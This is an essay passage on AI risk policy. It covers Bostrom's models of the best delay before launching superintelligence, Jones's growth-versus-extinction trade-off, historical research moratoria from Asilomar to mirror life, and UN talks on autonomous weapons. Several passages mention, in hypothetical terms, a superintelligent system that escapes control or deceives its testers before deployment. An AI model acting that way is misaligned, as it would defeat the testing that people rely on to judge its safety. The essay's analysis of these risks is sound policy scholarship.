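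In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. With a starting risk of 50%, it is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only four if it falls by 50% a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because too many people would die during a delay that barely reduced the risk.

The model's constant death rate overstates the loss of life from short delays. It assumes that 1 in 40 people (2.5%) die each year, which is about 200 million, but the actual figure is 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though far fewer than 1 in 40 will die next year. With the actual death rate in the formula, p* falls from 19% to about 6%. It would rise as today's population aged, but someone who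 starts at 50% should still wait well over a decade rather than nine years.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

Many economists give future benefits less weight simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people already expect, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%.

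Bostrom then makes two more adjustments. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which favours launching sooner. Extra years might also matter less to people who already expect many, which favours caution. He represents the second adjustment with a standard utility function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. He mainly uses γ = 0.26, a value from research in health economics.

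The next table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% annual discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

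None of these changes moves the date by more than a few years. Discounting can even favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement.

However, a person with a γ of 0.26 is fairly willing to gamble. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and a person with this γ would also refuse. But if they had 40 years left, then leaving discounting aside, they would accept a coin flip between living another 102 years and dying now. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them the table understates the best delay.

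### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this stage. His model has weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of slower progress, and very little after that.

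A pause is therefore most valuable just after developers become able to build superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this point lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, this strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", even includes speeding up the earlier stage to reach the windfall sooner.

How long to pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the expected outcome, because developers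 can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures.

This strategy only works if developers can stop when they get there. Bostrom would like the leading company to use up its lead on precautions, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He concedes that current leads are a few months, which would at best cover the period of very rapid progress. For a longer pause, the leader would need an agreement with its rivals or a government order, and Bostrom thinks both are more dangerous. A moratorium might drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the moratorium, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended.

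The strategy also assumes that researchers can safely study a superintelligent system before deploying it, because the formulas place the risk of AI catastrophe at the moment of launch. If a system could escape or deceive its testers, the most productive weeks of research would also be among the most dangerous, which would weaken the case for hurrying to reach them.

### Priority to the worst off

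The best launch date varies from person to person. In the example without discounting, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who can expect to live only five more years should, by the same formula, want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Poor and unhappy people also have reason to prefer an earlier date, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

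Many ethicists and policy analysts think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours launching sooner because the old and the sick are among the worst off and cannot wait for a safer launch. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who dies at 85 has had a full life and that the young deserve priority because they might not get one. He accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects it because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month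 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether society should risk a child's first 70 years to give an 85-year-old several hundred more.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

More than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting possible future people. He estimated that our local supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each lives about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

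Bostrom argued that this is a reason to put safety ahead of speed, although it appears to strongly favour speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as ten million years of that future. So anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should accept almost any realistic delay that makes extinction less likely. Discounting the future at 3% a year would defeat this argument, because almost nothing after the first few centuries would count, but Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting in moral questions.

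The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper quantifies this point.

The table below shows how much the acceptable delay depends on whose lives are counted. The middle column gives the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. The right-hand column gives the best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first four rows use Bostrom's 2026 formula without discounting, and the last assumes a billion-year future with no other dangers during the wait.

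| Who counts | Delay worth a one-point cut in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People with 5 years left, who could gain 1,400 | 3 weeks | None |
| Everyone alive (40 years left), who could gain 1,400 | 6 months | 9 years |
| People with 60 years left, who could gain 1,400 | 9 months | 13 years |
| Everyone alive, if success means 60 years instead of 40 | 3 years | 20 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 10 million years | About 170 years |

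Even in the last row, the best delay is far shorter than ten million years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, after about 170 years it is so small that further waiting gains almost nothing. Someone who counts all possible people therefore has reason to support a very long moratorium, but not a permanent ban, unless they think the risk can never be made small.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Delay would also postpone economic benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to gain them. He supposes AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. After ten years, average consumption would be 2.7 times today's level instead of 1.2 times.

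In his first model, each year of using advanced AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption and carries a small chance, δ, of extinction. The benefit a person gets from consuming an amount c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, unlike Bostrom's γ, which applies to length of life. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ times this ratio is less than the 10% growth it brings. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so at some point they should stop.

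If δ is 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If δ is 2%, they should never start, because 2% times six is 12%, which exceeds the 10% benefit. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration, which matters because doubling δ can change the answer from 40 years to none.

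His second model is closer to Bostrom's because the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
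|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, the benefit people can get from consumption has a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in this model, so it justifies a much larger risk. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medicine. If someone expects AI to make people richer but not healthier, the earlier estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century would be acceptable at γ = 2 but too high at γ = 3.

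These are averages, and the poor would gain most from growth. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries. People in those countries would have more reason to gamble on a large improvement. But if most of the new wealth went to people who are already rich, the gamble would be bad even on his figures, because extra consumption would benefit them little.

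Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. If AI only makes people richer, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, every later generation benefits too, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because in Jones's model society must use AI now or never. If it could wait until AI was safer, later generations would still get the longer lives, at less risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work is still reducing the danger. Houlden (2024) extended his model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

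### Objections to the medical assumptions

In Bostrom's formula, everyone's death rate becomes that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day of a successful launch. Even if a superintelligent system quickly designed the right treatments, doctors would have to test them, and companies or governments would have to produce them for eight billion people. Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to delay the medical benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence. Some of the same delays would presumably follow the launch of a superintelligent system. Many old people, who have the strongest claim to an early launch, would die in the meantime.

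Critics have also said that Bostrom neglects other ways to extend life. If ordinary research, or narrower AI tools, could slow ageing in the next few decades, many people now alive could survive a longer delay. Bostrom agrees that this would change the result. For example, he says that if we were confident the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In online replies to critics, he said that longevity research had been slow so far and that progress in it would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for superintelligence. A government could fund research into ageing while restricting the most powerful AI systems, which would reduce both the harm from delay and the risk from AI.

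### Objections about who gains and who dies

The formula treats the death of one person in ten as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom says so in a footnote, and Jones lists the same feature among the limits of his own model. One critic imagines a company that could kill a randomly chosen 96% of humanity and give each survivor 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the plan would pass the break-even test, yet almost everyone would consider it monstrous. Launching a superintelligence with a 96% chance of killing everyone would give each person the same odds, and it is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

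Bostrom answered that the simple model covers only life expectancy and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. These replies are fair, but in making them he concedes that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The later models have the same problem, since they also add up expected benefits without accounting for how the deaths are distributed.

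The formula also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but live under permanent domination. A small group might control the superintelligence and keep the treatments for itself, or use its power to abuse everyone else. For people who would rather die than live that way, this outcome is worse than extinction, so counting it as zero years of life makes the launch look too attractive. Bostrom discusses at length how the old and the poor differ in their interests, but he assumes that all of them would receive the longer lives. He leaves aside which countries or companies would benefit most.

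### Objections about what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that it would be paternalistic to insist they are mistaken about their own preferences. He also criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent, which a surgeon would need from the patient.

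Many people alive today also want their children and grandchildren to have good lives after they themselves die, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for living family members roughly cancels out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who would hurry for their parents' sake. He mentions that some people also care about those not yet born, but his calculations exclude this concern.

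In his online replies, Bostrom said he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one component of a more complex ethics and thinks it is useful to examine the components separately. He also argued that governments already act more as if they served current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to all possible future people, since they spend much less on preventing climate change than on amenities for the present population. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

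Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of his premise a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will remember the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions, while Bostrom can always say that he recommended nothing. The abstract partly supports this complaint, because it includes the person-affecting premise but opens with an unqualified claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery. Still, the premise is in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and a reader who rejects it can change the calculation.

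A small sacrifice for later generations can greatly reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait nine years, when the remaining risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

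## Scientists who halted their own research, from Asilomar to mirror life

Bostrom fears that a moratorium on AI might become permanent. The best-known scientific moratorium lasted only seven months. In July 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments because of a danger nobody had demonstrated. They then agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

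Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer-causing genes. Mertz dropped the experiment. The historian Doogab Yi writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter.

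At a conference in January 1973, Berg said that going ahead without a serious effort to find out the hazards would be playing Russian roulette with the researchers' own health and with the welfare of people who relied on their judgment. Francis Black of Yale worried more that precautions would slow cancer research. He said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives the research would save. Bostrom's argument about the harm of delay has the same form, but the risk he weighs is that everyone dies.

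Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a much easier way to join and copy DNA, using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. Other scientists soon asked for the materials. Time reported in *DOOMSDAY* that some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

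- making plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international conference early the next year. Its signatories admitted to acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

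About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They had few data and struggled to agree. On the last evening the lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience", as the magazine Distillations recounts in *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The next morning the organisers proposed letting most experiments resume, with stricter containment for riskier ones. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels:

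| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards can be assessed accurately and should be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets, restricted access |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
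| High | Could create a severe hazard for staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested host organisms |

The organisers relied most on biological containment, which means using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into guidelines in the summer of 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, facilities for the most dangerous known pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a weakened *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab, and EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm that the strain was safe. The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money because it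 funded the vast majority of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

### What the pause cost and what it secured

The moratorium delayed two types of experiment by seven months, and the guidelines delayed some work for longer. For example, scientists who wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided this requirement by building an artificial insulin gene, which it cloned in 1978. Insulin and other products took longer to arrive than people at Asilomar had predicted, but Berg and Singer attribute that to the difficulty of the experiments.

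The political damage was greater. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own three-month moratorium after Harvard applied to build a containment laboratory, and the city later wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous", and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, dismissed the scientists' moratorium as a silly emotional response. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that it took half a decade to repair relations between scientists and the public.

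Berg and Singer argue that scientists benefited in the end because their openness helped them avoid restrictive national laws and made officials willing to adopt rules that could be loosened quickly. Berg and Singer were defending their own decision, since they had organised the conference, but the rules were loosened quickly, which supports their argument.

It is harder to show that the pause made anyone safer. Berg and Singer report that researchers had done millions of experiments by 1995 with no documented hazard to public health, and that most experts had come to think the feared organisms were never dangerous. The moratorium probably prevented no disaster. It is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart their work, but it provides almost no evidence that stopping averts catastrophes. Watson's criticism still relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1974 could have known that the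 fears were groundless, and learning more was worth a seven-month delay.

Critics also questioned the scientists' right to decide for everyone else. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but left him out after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision".

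Berg could reply that pausing left the decision open, whereas continuing the research would have made it for everybody. This is a good defence of the moratorium, but not of the decision to resume, which the scientists also made largely by themselves.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually build one. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports that Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, thinks this is probably some way off, and that estimates range from 10 to 50 years.

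Szostak was one of 38 scientists who warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should make such organisms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could probably grow in nature, because some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and such nutrients exist in many environments and inside animals. Immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

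Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed the animal. The viruses that attack normal bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

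Scientists who warn against making mirror bacteria do not think containment would be enough. The bacteria could be made to depend on a nutrient absent from nature, but they might evolve to survive without it, or someone might make a mistake. Even if neither happened, another laboratory could copy the work and leave out the safeguard. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could spread such defences through every ecosystem. At Asilomar, scientists accepted a small chance that a weakened organism would escape, but that chance is much harder to accept if one escape could do permanent damage.

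Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. Their change of mind is stronger evidence than a warning from people with nothing to lose, although they were giving up a distant goal and not a working project. They recommended that:

- governments and institutions should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to pay for it;
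- nobody should produce a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell;
- regulators should consider monitoring purchases of the components of mirror DNA and RNA.

The prohibition is conditional, since the group would reconsider it if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe. The scientists wanted no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

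Others have since taken up the proposal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. In July 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that governments cannot wait and manage the harms as they appear, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board also warned of potentially catastrophic consequences.

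The same article mentions doubts among British scientific advisers, who noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also disrupt some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Adamala and colleagues' partial answer is that a bacterium the immune system cannot clear may not need any special means of infection. Nobody can test this directly without building the organism, so the group proposes testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

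RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict without impeding legitimate science. The hardest case may be the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror proteins for medicine but would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell, the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports in *Дзеркальне життя*.

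### He Jiankui's embryo editing

Geneticists tried to set a similar limit on editing human embryos, and one of them violated it. The gene-editing method CRISPR made it much easier to change an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate began much as the 1970s one had, with informal talks among scientists, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, then a large conference. In December 2015 the organisers of that conference declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing clinically until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

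In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had, although doctors could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus at conception. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans but not made them public. If the editing harms the twins, the non-identity problem does not excuse him, because he could have implanted the same embryos unedited.

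Chinese investigators found that He had raised his own money and deliberately evaded supervision. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two collaborators. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Meanwhile, scientists from seven countries had called for a global moratorium, under which each government would pledge not to allow the practice for a fixed period.

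The 2015 declaration could restrain researchers who cared about their colleagues' approval or needed grants from the usual funders. He Jiankui worked outside that system with a small team, and the authorities acted only after the twins were born. Punishing him may deter others, but it cannot reverse a change that the twins could pass on to their children.

### Whether AI developers could do the same

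Restraint is easier when only a few laboratories can do the work, outsiders can recognise the forbidden experiments, stopping costs little profit, and governments are not racing for a military advantage. Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team to edit human embryos. But the leading developers are so close in capability that one company's pause would achieve little unless the others joined it. None of them stopped training when an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023.

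Dangerous AI work is partly recognisable. A biologist in 1974 could tell from the ingredients whether an experiment fell under the moratorium. A regulator can detect a very large training run from its chips and electricity use, but cannot tell from these what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can also make an existing model more dangerous without training a new one, by giving it more autonomy.

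The financial incentive to keep going is much stronger in AI than it was in biology, and even the biologists became less careful once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. In early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. Genentech started with $100,000 of venture capital, whereas Anthropic's November share offering raised roughly $80 billion. A company that stopped developing frontier AI would also give up its main business.

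AI also fails the military condition. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Many governments had therefore formally renounced the most obvious military use of the new techniques, though the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the treaty. The US and Chinese governments have made no such promise about AI, and Trump wants to protect the American lead.

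The NIH had a further advantage over any AI regulator because it paid for most of the research, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI. A government might get similar leverage by controlling the supply of advanced chips, but it would need a law or an export rule and could not rely on scientists' goodwill.

One could still object that the biologists were giving up much less than AI companies would be. Adamala and colleagues say the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria are limited and that scientists can make mirror molecules in other ways. With AI, the danger and the medical benefits may come from the same model, and narrower tools would probably not provide everything Bostrom or Amodei hopes for. Scientists' willingness to forgo mirror bacteria is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would, or should, forgo superintelligence.

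Mirror life also supplies the best argument on the other side. Profit and military advantage are reasons to build something only if its owner can use it safely. A state that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own people and crops, which is why RAND thinks even global competitors could agree to prevent their creation. If nobody could control a superintelligent system, its builder would also be endangering itself, and the usual reasons to race would disappear.

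This argument works only if the competitors believe that control would fail. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria could reason from well-tested facts about how immune systems recognise molecules. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape control, and each improvement before that point may bring its owner money and power. A company could believe that uncontrollable superintelligence would be a disaster and still think its next model is safe enough to build.

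The 1974 letter is therefore a better model for AI than hoping developers will renounce the technology. It named particular experiments and asked for a delay until scientists understood the hazards or could contain them. AI developers could, for example, agree to defer training runs in which models design their successors until independent testers were satisfied with the safeguards. They would also need a standard for ending the delay. Biologists could test whether weakened bacteria met the limit of one survivor in 100 million outside the laboratory, but AI developers have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape.

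## Prohibiting autonomy in weapons and AI agents

Some critics want to prohibit AI systems that act without human control, however intelligent those systems are. They favour this rule because autonomy is easier to recognise than the risk that a model will escape its developers' control, which developers cannot yet measure. The rule would ban a crude drone that picks its own targets but allow a brilliant model that only answers questions. Governments have discussed banning autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and researchers have more recently proposed a similar ban on civilian AI agents.

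### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted text that new rules could include.

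The GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition does not require intelligence, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses the target and decides when to fire.

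According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that soldiers have selected, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets from which the weapon selects. So a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley would count as autonomous.

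Many governments favour a two-part approach, which prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. The 2025 draft would prohibit:

- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war);
- any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires.

Armies could use other autonomous weapons if they limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and can switch the weapons off in time. The weapons should not be able to change their missions significantly without human intervention.

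The first prohibition adds little, because existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully. In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a broader ban that would cover autonomous weapons that target people directly. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is a moral wrong that better technology cannot fix (WUWM, *Killer robots*, 2026).

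A large majority of states want to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it will support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe. A French analyst quoted in the article calls this position calculated ambiguity.

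Opponents argue that existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful. India did not oppose further work, but warned against rules that would stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research.

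The experts agreed on a final report that month, but only after Russia, the United States and others weakened it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations and predictability. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed starting treaty negotiations at the November review conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted five years to discuss non-binding guidelines.

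The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one. It might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

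A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of today's drone warfare. WUWM reports that the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, which humans still control remotely.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have given another reason to prohibit autonomous weapons, which is that nobody could fairly take the blame for what they do. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

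1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. So neither of them is to blame if one of those actions causes harm.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought that society would have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

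In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the commander did not control its choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow added the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

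Making the machine legally liable would not help the victims. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a machine that owns nothing cannot pay damages, and that its makers could use its liability to avoid their own.

The best reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who deploy an unpredictable system are answerable for that choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends an aircraft despite knowing that it may attack surrendering soldiers has chosen to put them at risk. If the manufacturer hid the results of failed tests, much of the blame moves to the manufacturer. The first premise is too strong, because people can be to blame for an outcome they could not predict in detail if they could foresee that kind of harm and had a reasonable alternative.

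This reply also explains why the draft rule that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" can be fair. The rule itself establishes only who will be held to account, not whether that is fair. Holding a commander to account is fair because the commander chose to deploy the weapon, at least when they knew the risk and were free to refuse.

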